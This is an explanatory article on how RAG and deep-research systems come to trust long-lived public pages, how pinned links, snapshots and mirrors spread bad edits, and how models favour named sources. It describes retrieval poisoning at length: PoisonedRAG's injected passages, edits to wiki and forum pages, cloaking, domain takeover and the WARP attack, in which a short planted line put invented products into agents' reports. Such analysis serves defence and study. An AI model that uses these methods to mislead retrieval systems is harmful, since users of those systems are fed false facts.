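# Standing trust in long-lived public pages: how retrieval systems come to rely on them and how pinned references fail

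## How retrieval systems use public pages

Many AI systems look things up before they answer. A language model alone has only what it learned in training, which stops at some date and has gaps, so developers connect it to outside text such as an encyclopedia, a company's own files, or web search results. The answers then depend on what those sources contained when the system read them or when someone copied them. Such systems often rely on long-lived public pages, such as encyclopedia articles, popular forum threads and official documentation, and accept them before reading their current text. Standing trust is this acceptance of a page or host in advance, by a system or the person who set it up, regardless of its current text.

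How much harm a bad edit does to an answer depends on the route by which the page reaches the model.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, divide such a system into a database of texts, a retriever that searches it, and the model. The work runs in this order:

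1. The operator collects texts, for instance from Wikipedia, news sites or internal files, and usually cuts them into passages.
2. An encoder indexes each passage. It turns the words into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When a question Q arrives, the retriever searches for the closest passages. For each passage T it computes a score S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g are the encoders for questions and passages and Sim measures how close two embeddings are, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them. It keeps the k passages with the highest scores.
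4. The software places those k passages in the prompt, next to the question.
5. The model answers from the prompt.
6. In many products the model, or a further program, adds citations that link statements to the addresses of the passages.

The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, and takes no account of the passage's truth, date or author. This makes poisoning possible, which means placing false or manipulative text where a system will retrieve it or where a developer will train a model on it. Zou and colleagues reason that a false passage can change an answer only if it scores high enough for the retriever to pick it and then leads the model to the false answer. They added five such passages per question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones and got the answer they wanted for 97% of the questions they targeted in one standard set. They tested models of the GPT-4 and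 LLaMA-2 generation, so the percentage is dated, but both conditions still apply to any system that retrieves text before answering. An exposure occurs only when a system retrieves altered text during a run.

The operator of a classic RAG system collects and indexes pages well before a user asks a question, so the system answers from a copy. If someone corrects a page on Tuesday, the system keeps using Monday's text until the operator collects the page again.

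### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent plans many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, split the job into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. The agent breaks a broad question into sub-goals and writes search queries for each. In their formal definition, those queries depend on the plan, the current sub-goal and the evidence gathered so far. In plain RAG, the user's question fixes the search, so earlier evidence doesn't affect it. A misleading page can therefore give an agent a wrong fact and also misdirect its later searches.

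The two designs also differ in scale. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), RAG retrieves once per question from a curated or private collection, while deep research retrieves tens to hundreds of times from the open web. A task in Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* can take several minutes, and Google advertises analysis across hundreds of public web sources.

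Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that writes and saves a plan, then starts subagents that search in parallel and report back. The lead agent decides whether to search further. When it has enough, it hands the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the report and the documents to find where each claim came from. This final step doesn't establish whether the page was right at the time.

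Citations also give an incomplete account of a system's sources. With OpenAI's *Web search*, a model can search, open a page and search within it. Developers can request the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites, so a page can influence a report without being cited. A citation usually gives an address and a title, which is much less than provenance, the record of who wrote a passage, where and when, and how it reached the system. Citations can also provide weak support. Luo and colleagues point to a 2023 measurement in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in AI search engines' answers.

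The usual shorthand is that RAG reads a stored collection and deep research reads the live web. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, draws the line there. It is roughly right. But *DAGent* (2026), a paper on planning for such agents, ran the same design on a fixed stored collection in one test and with live Google search in another. Commercial tools blur the line further:

- OpenAI fetches live pages by default and lets developers switch to stored results only.
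- The tool in Google's *URL context*, which reads addresses that the user supplies, tries an internal index first and fetches the page live only if the index lacks it. Google Cloud's *URL context* carries a warning that the index may be out of date.
- According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, fetched text may come from a cache, a temporary store of earlier fetches, and may not be the latest version at that address.

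An agent that "reads the web" may be reading a copy of uncertain age rather than the live page, and the person who asked the question will rarely know which.

### Standing trust and trust anchors

Standing trust is easiest to see in a settings file. OpenAI lets a developer restrict searches to as many as 100 allowed domains. Its worked example, a question about a diabetes drug, allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The list is reasonable, but somebody chooses it before opening any page, and it covers whatever those domains and their subdomains publish later.

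The same trust can also arise less formally. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its research agents chose content farms, sites that produce text to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs, so its engineers added advice on source quality to the prompts. Luo and colleagues report that most systems leave the model to judge credibility, which it does partly by a source's apparent authority. They think a basic weakness of filtering by source is that it uses the publisher's identity as a proxy for the content's credibility.

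A trust anchor is a source that a system accepts without further proof and uses as a basis for trusting other things. The term comes from digital certificates, which are signed statements that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. The organisations that sign them are called certificate authorities, and browsers have a built-in list of these. When a browser connects to an unfamiliar site, it follows the chain of signatures until it reaches an authority on that list, and checks no further. In *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*, Abley, Schlyter and colleagues define a trust anchor as an authority "for which trust is assumed and not derived", and add that the decision to trust it is made outside the system that relies on it. Similarly, under one definition in *trust anchor*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, the key is built in or delivered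 through a separate secure channel, and no other trusted party vouches for it.

An allowed domain fits this description well, but it has no equivalent of a certificate authority's signature, which no longer verifies if anyone changes the signed statement. Nobody can sign a web page's next edit in advance, because the text does not exist yet. A secure connection shows only that the text came from the named server and was not altered on the way, so a vandal's edit also passes this check.

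*Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) describes a trust anchor in the strict sense as a public key together with data that restricts the kinds of information for which it is authoritative. An anchor can also have start and end dates. Abley and colleagues print the entry for the first key of the internet's root directory of names, which was valid from 15 July 2010 to 11 January 2019. By contrast, an entry on a list of allowed domains covers every subject on the host and normally has no expiry date.

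### Six kinds of reference

Operators and documentation writers use "link", "pinned" and "archived" loosely. The useful test is who can change what the system reads, and until when.

A live address is one that the system finds during a run, usually through a search engine, and reads as it stands at that moment. Anyone who can edit the page or who runs its host can change what the system reads, right up until the fetch. When the system uses a search engine, ranking determines whether it finds the page at all.

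A pinned address is a web address that someone has told the system to consult, for example in a prompt or a settings file. Pinning fixes the address but not the contents, so the page's editors and host can still change the text whenever they like. So can anyone who later gains control of the address. The system keeps going back even after the address is sold, lapses or is stolen, whereas a fresh search might have led it elsewhere.

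A pinned revision is a reference to one numbered or dated version of a page, such as those wikis keep. Later edits to the page do not change that version, but the host stores it and could delete it or return different text under the same number or date. The larger risk is that whoever picks the revision chooses a bad one.

A system can pin a page's contents by storing the text or its hash and checking any later fetch against it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A system that stores the text can read its own copy, which outside editors can't change. If it stores only the hash, it has to fetch the page again, and it gets an error instead of a figure if the page has changed. Either way, only the keeper of the stored text or hash can change what the system accepts.

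A snapshot is a copy of a whole site or collection, made at a set time and reused afterwards. Any editor of the source can influence the snapshot until it is made, but after that only whoever keeps the copy controls it. The collection behind a RAG system is often a snapshot, even if its operator doesn't call it one.

A mirror is a copy of a page or site hosted by someone other than the original publisher. Its operator can change the text at any time. Editors of the original can also change the text, but only if the mirror copies from the source again.

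### The dosing page

A hypothetical page on a medicine correctly gives a maximum dose of 40 mg a day. At 10:00 an editor changes this to 400 mg. At 11:00 a monthly snapshot copies the whole site, and at 12:00 a mirror makes its daily copy. At 12:30 another editor restores 40 mg and adds a line about the mistake.

| Reference | When the system gets 400 mg | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Live address | 10:00 to 12:30, if search leads to the page | 2.5 hours |
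| Pinned address | 10:00 to 12:30, on every consultation | 2.5 hours |
| Pinned revision, chosen at 09:00 | Never | None |
| Pinned revision, chosen at 11:30 | From 11:30 until someone changes the reference | No limit |
| Pinned contents, text or hash taken at 09:00 | Never | None |
| Pinned contents, text stored at 11:30 | From 11:30 until someone replaces the text | No limit |
| Pinned contents, hash only, taken at 11:30 | 11:30 to 12:30, then an error | 1 hour |
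| Snapshot of 11:00 | From 11:00 until the next monthly copy | About 30 days |
| Mirror | From 12:00 until noon the next day | 24 hours |

The times for live and pinned addresses assume that the system fetches the page live. A cache that stored the page at 12:25 could keep returning 400 mg after the correction.

The snapshot extends the error from two and a half hours to about 720, and the correction does not shorten that time. Different timing could also have kept the error out of the copies. If the bad edit had come at 11:05, the snapshot would have missed it, and if the mirror had copied the page at 13:00 instead of noon, it would never have shown the error.

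Pinning a revision or a text protects a system only if the pinned version is correct. A pin made at 09:00 keeps the good version, but one made at 11:30 keeps the bad version and shuts out the later correction. A system that checks the page against the 09:00 hash correctly rejects it from 10:00, but still rejects it after the 12:30 repair because the repaired page contains a new line. This prevents a wrong dose from getting through, but leaves the system without a dose until someone approves the new text.

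### What an attacker can do

None of those times depend on motive. The 10:00 edit could have been a typing mistake. Luo and colleagues rank attackers' capabilities on a scale from C0, which covers failures with no adversary, up to C6. Four abilities matter most for references to public pages, and the scale directly covers only two of them.

The most common assumption in the research is that attackers publish their own pages (C1). These attackers don't know what users will ask and don't control search ranking, so their pages must rank well enough on their own to be retrieved. The pages can reach systems that fetch live addresses or use snapshots that include the open web. A list of allowed domains keeps most of them out, but if an allowed site lets strangers post, a new thread there receives the same trust as the site.

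An attacker who edits someone else's page (C2), as in the dosing-page case, benefits from the page's existing ranking and reputation, so filters against new or unknown domains don't help. The edit appears immediately at live and pinned addresses, and reaches snapshots and mirrors when they next copy the page.

The survey has no separate level for taking over an address. The attacker might register a lapsed domain or get into an abandoned account. In one respect this is worse than editing someone else's page, because no other editor is left to restore the text. Pinned addresses are the most vulnerable, because the system returns to them regardless. If a whole host changes hands, pinned revisions also become unreliable, because the new owner decides what an old version number returns, but pinned contents remain reliable.

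Running a copy has no level of its own either. The nearest is C6, control of the supply chain, meaning the search services, crawlers, tool servers and sub-agents between the web and the model. None of the 34 primary studies that Luo and colleagues coded examines an attacker with that kind of control, so evidence on this route is scarce. When an attacker alters a copy, the original page doesn't change, so a reader who checks it finds nothing wrong. Anyone who controls an address or a copy can get a similar result by cloaking, which means serving altered text to the agent and the ordinary page to people. The survey lists cloaking among the attacks open to anyone with a website, but none of the 34 studies examines it specifically.

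## Why long-lived pages receive standing trust

A page can gain standing trust in four places: a search engine's ranking, an operator's list of allowed domains, the stored collections researchers use for experiments, and a language model's tendency to favor some named sources over others. In all four, the trust is attached to an address, a copy or a name, so a recent edit does little to change it.

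### Ranking by reputation

A search engine can't check whether billions of pages are true, so it relies on indirect signs of quality. The best known is links. PageRank, Google's original method, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. For a page p the score is

r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over the pages q that link to p, ω(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is a decay factor, usually 0.85. Each page splits its score among the pages it links to, and every page also gets the same small fixed share. Spammers exploited this by building many pages that all link to one target.

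Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, changed the fixed share. In TrustRank only a few sites that a person has inspected, the seeds, receive it:

t = α · T · t + (1 − α) · d

Here t is the list of trust scores, T records which sites link to which, and d is zero for every site except the approved seeds. Trust passes along links and shrinks at each step, because each site divides its score among its links and α then reduces what arrives. Leaving α aside, if two seeds each have a score of 1, and one has two links and the other three, a site they both link to gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

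Gyöngyi and colleagues chose their seeds partly for how likely they were to last. They started from 31 million sites in the AltaVista search engine's index and ranked them by how much of the web a reader could reach by following links out of them. They took the top 25,000 and dropped every site that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi inspected the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178. To pass, a site had to be free of spam and have an identifiable authority in control of its contents, such as a government body, a university or a company, because such sites were less likely to degrade in the short run. Outside seed selection, age helps indirectly, since an old page has had more years to collect links.

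TrustRank worked well against spam. When the researchers sorted sites into 20 groups by score and checked a sample, the top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, while spam made up nearly a fifth of the second-highest PageRank group. But they were looking for sites that set out to mislead search engines, so a site full of honest mistakes counted as good.

They also acknowledged the method's weaknesses. A respectable message board without moderators passes trust to whatever strangers link to in their posts. Spammers can copy something useful, such as Unix documentation, to attract honest links and then pass the benefit on through hidden links. More than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so the method could give them trust only if they were seeds. *Topical TrustRank*, a follow-up, adds that a small seed set may leave whole subjects uncovered. Gyöngyi also left 22 hosts of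 personal web pages out of the evaluation because they had too many uncontrolled editors for him to call a whole host good or bad, a problem that wikis and forums share.

Some of this survives in modern search. The US Department of Justice published notes of a call with a Google engineer as an exhibit from its case against the company. The notes describe PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source" that feeds a quality score. That score is "largely static" and depends mostly on the site rather than the query. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* describes it as "trustworthiness". PageRank is one element in a complex scoring system, according to the judge's description reported in PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*. Still, a page on a highly rated site starts with an advantage on almost every question,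 and a bad edit to the page doesn't remove that advantage.

AI search products adopt only part of this ranking. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked answers to commercial questions for 90 days. It found that the engines rewrite each question into sub-queries, rank pages by how well they match in meaning, and cite mostly from the top of that ranking, which differs from Google's and Bing's. An audit of 55,393 queries by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, summarised in *User First Intelligence* (2026), found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its results, were missing from the first page of ordinary results.

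### Allowed domains and frozen collections

An operator who writes a list of allowed domains does only the seed-picking step of TrustRank. Listed hosts get full trust and all others get none. This removes the problem of good sites that link to bad ones, but it also means that a listed host keeps its trust even if it loses its links. An ordinary site would lose its standing in that case, because a search engine recomputes link scores as the web changes.

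Trusting a whole host is fairly safe when the host is a health agency whose staff write every page, and much less safe when it is a wiki or forum. OpenAI's list of examples roughly matches this distinction.

Research collections create trust in another way. To compare two retrieval methods fairly, researchers must test both on the same texts, so they store a copy of Wikipedia or part of the web and use it for years. One standard test set, Natural Questions, pairs real Google queries with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. A system scores when it returns the marked answer. If the article was wrong when it was copied, a system gets credit for repeating the error and none for giving the correct answer.

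Testing against a fixed copy of Wikipedia does little harm when comparing methods, because every method faces the same errors. But it provides almost no evidence about how far to trust Wikipedia today, because the articles in the test never change. Even security research starts by assuming that the stored text can be trusted. Zou and colleagues, for example, counted every original passage in their database as clean. Developers who train or tune systems on such tests reward them for agreeing with the stored copy. It is conjecture that this makes a model favour Wikipedia later, though an experiment with invented shops, described below, shows that training can create such a preference.

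### Which domains AI search products cite

Wikipedia is the most cited domain in most counts. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that it ranked first in Google's ordinary results (cited for 81% of queries), Google's AI Overviews (28%) and OpenAI's Search GPT (49%). The two Google figures differ partly because the ordinary results page nearly always has nine or ten links, while an overview appeared for only 57.8% of queries and had seven references on average.

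The same dominance looks small when measured as a share of all citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of generative search engines, found that Wikipedia supplied 3.6% of citations, the medical archive PubMed Central 3.3%, the journal platform ScienceDirect 2.1% and Reddit 1.6%. The two results are compatible, because a domain can appear in half of all answers and still account for one link in thirty. The list also includes the US Environmental Protection Agency, the UN's climate panel and climate.gov, so the questions evidently leaned towards climate, and the order would differ for other subjects.

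How concentrated citations are depends heavily on the product. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that the top 20 domains received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu's own publishing platform, Baijiahao, accounted for 20.0% of Wenxin's citations, so who owns a source can matter as much as its reputation.

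News citations are also concentrated in a few outlets. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations that 12 models gave to real users between March and May 2025. About 9% were to news outlets. For OpenAI's models, the top 20 outlets received 67.3% of those news citations, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top 20 received 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. These models are now old, and the shares have probably changed.

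User demand doesn't seem to explain why retrieval systems cite Wikipedia. *Search Arena* (2025), which gathered the conversations Yang used, found that people preferred answers with more citations but slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia.

None of these counts proves that a model trusts a domain. Wikipedia has an article on nearly everything, so any system that looks for relevant text will cite it often. To separate trust from relevance, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and change the source named on it.

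### Models' preferences among named sources

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models from six providers favor some sources over others in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They asked each model directly which of two sources was better. They also asked it to choose between two news stories, research papers or product offers that had the same meaning but different source names, and showed each pair in both orders. If only the text mattered, the model would choose each source half the time.

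The larger models had strong preferences, and where preferences were strong, the models ranked the sources in much the same order. Some of this looks like good judgement. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. Other results look brittle. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its X handle, which suggests the model hadn't connected the two. Models mostly recognised a source under different names when the names looked alike, and Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by using a similar name.

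A later experiment used 3,855 real news events from AllSides, a site that sets articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. Each model chose one of three articles with the outlet names hidden, with the names shown, with an instruction not to favour any outlet, or with the names swapped among the articles. Swapping the names noticeably changed the choices. Articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often when labelled as coming from a left-leaning or centrist one. The instruction did little to reduce the skew, and in some models increased it.

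Those models were already small or old when the paper appeared. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question with 12 agents, including newer models such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents ran their own web searches for 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers. A separate model, which was not given web addresses or source names, assessed how many of the user's requirements each result met. Song and colleagues used these assessments to compare equally good results at the same place in the list, for the four most common sources in each of the three fields. In 110 of the 144 combinations of agent and source, the agent clearly preferred or avoided the source.

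They also looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent picked exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent picked the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Some of that gap must come from differences between the items other than the name, because preference scores moved by only about six percentage points in each direction when Song and colleagues hid addresses and source names and then restored them. Relabelling is a cleaner test because it holds the text constant. Agents chose an item more often under a preferred source's name in every model and every field, by between 2.5 and 64.7 points.

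The same paper shows how training can produce such a habit. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products with invented shop names. The training always rewarded choosing the better product, but one shop's name was on that product in 80% of the pairs. When the trained models then compared equally good products, they still chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. Models trained with the name on the better product in only 20% of pairs chose it 25% to 29% of the time, and those trained on an even split chose it about 50% of the time. The models had learned to use the name as a shortcut for quality, even though the training never rewarded the name itself.

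The shortcut matters most when information is missing. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 points. A page that omits its date or evidence may benefit similarly, though the experiment covered only shopping.

Labels can also change which source a model credits for an answer. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 questions with retrieved passages, only one of which held the answer. They had Llama 3 rewrite passages without changing the information, then labelled each passage as written by a human or by a language model, either correctly or the wrong way round. When the passage with the answer was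 human-written, 59.9% of Llama 3's citations pointed to it under correct labels and 44.8% under swapped ones. GPT-4's share fell from 66.1% to 60.3%. When the passage with the answer was machine-written, a false "human" label raised Llama 3's share from 45.4% to 57.2%.

The label mostly affected the citations. The answers hardly changed, with Llama 3's share of correct answers going from 79.0% to 76.2% in the first of those comparisons. In the main experiment the label was only the word "human", with no name attached, so the study is better evidence of a general preference for human authorship than of trust in any particular author.

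### Conflicting facts and repetition

In most of these studies, a model chooses a product, an article or a citation. Retrieval systems face a harder problem when two passages disagree about a fact. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how models handle such disagreements, using 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from four families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

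Everything in the test is fictional, so that a model can't fall back on what it already knows. The researchers built 7,440 pairs of small tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in a pair differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions are equally plausible. They attributed the tables to invented newspapers, government agencies, private individuals or social media accounts, and asked the model to answer A or B. Source preference is the change that the attribution makes:

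SP = P(A, with sources shown) − P(A, with no sources shown)

A positive value means that A's source moved the model towards A more than B's source moved it towards B. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because position in the list also affects a model's choice.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, and 11 models put both institutional kinds above both individual ones. They also favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The agencies and newspapers didn't exist, so they had no track record. The models trusted them based on their type, and might trust a new website with an official-sounding name in the same way.

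Repeating a claim could overturn that order. Schuster and colleagues paired one government table with a conflicting claim from social media, the weakest kind of source, and presented the claim in three ways. The average shifts below come from the preprint.

| How the social media claim appeared | Outcome | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different accounts | All 13 models switched to social media | 33.9 points |
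| One table, naming both accounts | Models stayed with the government | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, from one account | All but one model switched to social media | 30.0 points |

Naming two witnesses above a single table had little effect on the models, while presenting one witness twice had almost as much effect as presenting two different witnesses. The models responded to repeated text, and independent support made little difference. This is a practical weakness in a RAG system because near-identical copies of a passage score about the same, so the retriever may pick several of them.

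Instructing models to assess the sources' credibility before answering weakened the repetition bias, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore froze the original model and trained a copy to match it when nothing was repeated and to keep its answers steady when one table appeared twice. Combined with the credibility instruction, this training reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences, according to the published version. The preprint gave 99.8% and 88.8%.

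Even the lower figures are encouraging, but they come from one small model, Gemma-3-4B, in a test with tidy tables, two possible answers and no option to reason or abstain. Removing duplicates before the model sees them would work just as well in that setting. The researchers point out that removing them is harder on the real web, where copies differ in wording and agreement between separate sources is real evidence.

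The correction also creates a risk, because it restores the model's initial preference for the government table. That preference works when the table is correct. But if somebody has altered the official page, a model with this training will be more likely to keep the altered figure, even when several weaker sources have the correct one.

### The argument from track record

Engineers who trust long-lived pages have a respectable argument, which runs in three steps:

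1. Many people have read the page, and some of them could correct it.
2. Errors therefore tend to disappear.
3. Today's text therefore inherits the reliability of yesterday's.

A busy encyclopedia article is the best case because it has many readers and editors, so an obvious mistake won't last. Its reliability depends on the share of time it is wrong, which is roughly how often bad edits occur multiplied by how long each one lasts. If, to use invented figures, the article gets one bad edit a day and editors remove it after ten minutes, it is wrong about 0.7% of the time.

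Even here the third step claims too much. The argument supports confidence in text that has lasted, such as a paragraph that has survived three years of readers. But a number that somebody changed ten minutes ago appears under the same title at the same address and gets the same trust, even though the newest text on a page is the text the fewest people have checked.

A rarely read article fails at the first step. Suppose it gets one bad edit every five years and nobody notices for six months. It gets far fewer bad edits than the busy article, but it is wrong 10% of the time, about 14 times as often. Its age is not evidence of reliability, because years without readers don't test its accuracy. A list of allowed domains still gives both articles the same trust, as does any quality score for the whole site.

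Readers of a popular forum thread usually can't edit the original post. They can reply, vote or complain to a moderator, but the post stays as it was. A correction may well appear further down, where a person who scrolls will find it, but a RAG system that splits the page into passages can retrieve the mistake without the correction. Votes can mislead too, because they reflect what readers thought when they voted and remain after the advice has gone out of date.

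The argument fails when a domain lapses. The first two steps may have been true of the old site, but its readers checked a text that is gone, and whoever registers the address next can put anything there. Domains go offline often enough for this to matter. Gyöngyi and colleagues sampled 1,000 sites from across the range of PageRank scores and found that 96 no longer existed or didn't respond.

The case for standing trust is still strong in ordinary use. A deep-research agent may read hundreds of pages for one report and can't investigate each from scratch. A good prior, or starting estimate of a source's reliability, also makes imperfect checks more useful, because the sensible response to a warning depends on where the page came from. Suppose that 98% of the pages from a well-kept source are right, and that an automatic check flags 80% of wrong pages and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. Of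 every 1,000 pages, it flags 16 that are wrong and 98 that are right. A system with no prior would discard all 114, even though about six in seven are right. If the same check is run on an unknown source that is right only 60% of the time, 84% of the flagged pages are wrong.

The measurements lend some support to the idea that this shortcut usually leads to good sources. Of the news citations that Yang could rate for quality, between 90% and 96% went to high-quality outlets, depending on the provider. However, indiatimes.com, the news domain that Google's models cited most, had a low rating. Song and colleagues found that agents tended to prefer sources whose items met users' requirements well.

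However, a prior should yield to contrary evidence on the page itself, and in Song's comparisons it often didn't. A track record also averages over errors that nobody deliberately timed, so it doesn't measure the risk of an error timed to coincide with a snapshot. If the dosing page in the previous section had no other error that year, it was right 99.97% of the time, yet the monthly snapshot still captured the wrong dose.

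## Edits to live pages that systems already retrieve

An attacker who edits a page that already ranks well doesn't have to get a new page into the search results. How much the edit changes an AI system's answers depends on how often the system retrieves the page and what the model does with the new text. Researchers have measured both, though mostly for forum threads and hardly at all for encyclopedia articles.

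### How often the same pages come back

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that different search queries often lead deep-research agents to the same pages. An attacker can't know the queries in advance, because the agent writes them itself, but this gives less protection when different queries lead to the same pages.

The three researchers, at Cornell Tech, studied pages on eight platforms that host user-generated content: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. They began with 230 questions on 199 topics, chosen because community pages were likely to turn up and manipulation could do harm. GPT-5.1 wrote ten rephrasings of each question, and filling in place and product names brought the total to 4,334. From these they drew 11 topics at random, containing 176 questions. The topics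 included cancelling Comcast's internet service, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, cryptocurrency, dating apps for divorced men over 50 and supplements for weight loss.

They put all 176 questions to three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which searched Google and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each page they computed a recurrence score:

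ρ(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) · Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

Here Q is the set of questions on one topic, R(q) is the set of pages the system retrieved for question q, and the bracket equals 1 if page u is among them and 0 if not. The score is the share of questions for which the system retrieved the page. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, so that video's score is 1.

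Between 17% and 23% of the pages that STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink retrieved came from the eight platforms. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one of these pages for more than one question. STORM, which searches most widely, had 163 such recurring pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of them, so an edit to one of those pages could reach both systems. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic, and STORM had 48 for cancelling Comcast but one for weight-loss supplements.

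Zhang and colleagues also ran the questions through two commercial products, where they could see the citations but not the searches. Gemini Deep Research cited the eight platforms in 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%), and at least one of their pages recurred in every topic. OpenAI Deep Research cited the platforms in three of its 748 citations (0.4%). It may retrieve fewer such pages, discard more of them, or read them and cite something else, so 0.4% is a minimum for how much of this material it reads.

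### A simulated edit

To run their test without posting false text where people and search engines could find it, Zhang and colleagues built GEOSTORM, a program that sits between a research system and its search service. When a search returns a page on the target list, GEOSTORM adds the false text to that result before passing it on, leaving the live page unchanged. It adds text only to pages the search has already returned, so the simulated attacker gets no help with ranking.

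The attack is called WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. In its simplest form, it targeted the user-written page that a given system had retrieved most often for a given topic. The false text was about 13 words recommending an invented product, restaurant or service. Reddit blocks the simple requests that the systems use to fetch whole pages, so they read the false text as part of a search snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a link.

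For each run the researchers recorded exposure (E), meaning that the search returned the altered text to the system; citation (C), meaning that the report cited the altered page; and mention (M), meaning that the report named the invented thing. No report named it without exposure, so the overall success rate is a product of two factors:

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs. Its report named the invented thing in 50.6% of those runs, which works out to about 31% of all reports.

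| System | Altered pages per topic | Runs with exposure | Named it, given exposure | Named it, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the false text. In the results (fourth column, single altered page), that range is the share of reports that named the invented thing among runs that had retrieved the false text. Across all reports, altering one page succeeded 22% to 37% of the time. That is still a lot for 13 words on one page, when the attacker knows neither the user's question nor the agent's queries.

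The design of each system explains some of the differences. Co-STORM puts every snippet it retrieves into its store of findings, and it cited the altered page in every run that retrieved it. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar in meaning to each section of its report, which filters out some of the false text. When the researchers altered every retrieved thread in a subreddit, one of Reddit's topic communities, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but only 20.0% of its reports named the invented thing, slightly fewer than when one page was altered. The share of reports naming it rose to 51.4% for STORM, which has no such filter.

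A snippet is a favourable place for false text because it contains little else. The researchers therefore repeated the test with whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words of false text at the end of each. With three altered threads per topic, the false text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the systems read. In runs with exposure, Co-STORM named the invented thing in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Those rates are 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with three altered snippets, so dilution helped only modestly. Co-STORM and STORM join the text they retrieve and cut it off at a word limit, so a stranger's last comment can get in with the rest of the thread. OmniThink chooses among passages, which helps explain its lower rate, but it still cited an altered page in 75.7% of runs with exposure.

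### What the simulation leaves out

Results for single topics are much less certain than the totals. An invented roadside-assistance company got into 67% of Co-STORM's exposed reports and all of STORM's, while an invented cryptocurrency got into 30% of Co-STORM's and none of STORM's. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that models screen an unknown coin more strictly than an unknown towing service, which is plausible. But they ran nearly the same test twice for the Comcast topic, with one altered page and about 13 words each time, and Co-STORM's rate was 41.2% in one and 72.2% in the other. Those percentages are consistent with 7 of 17 runs and 13 of 18. With so few runs, different wording or chance can move the result by 30 points.

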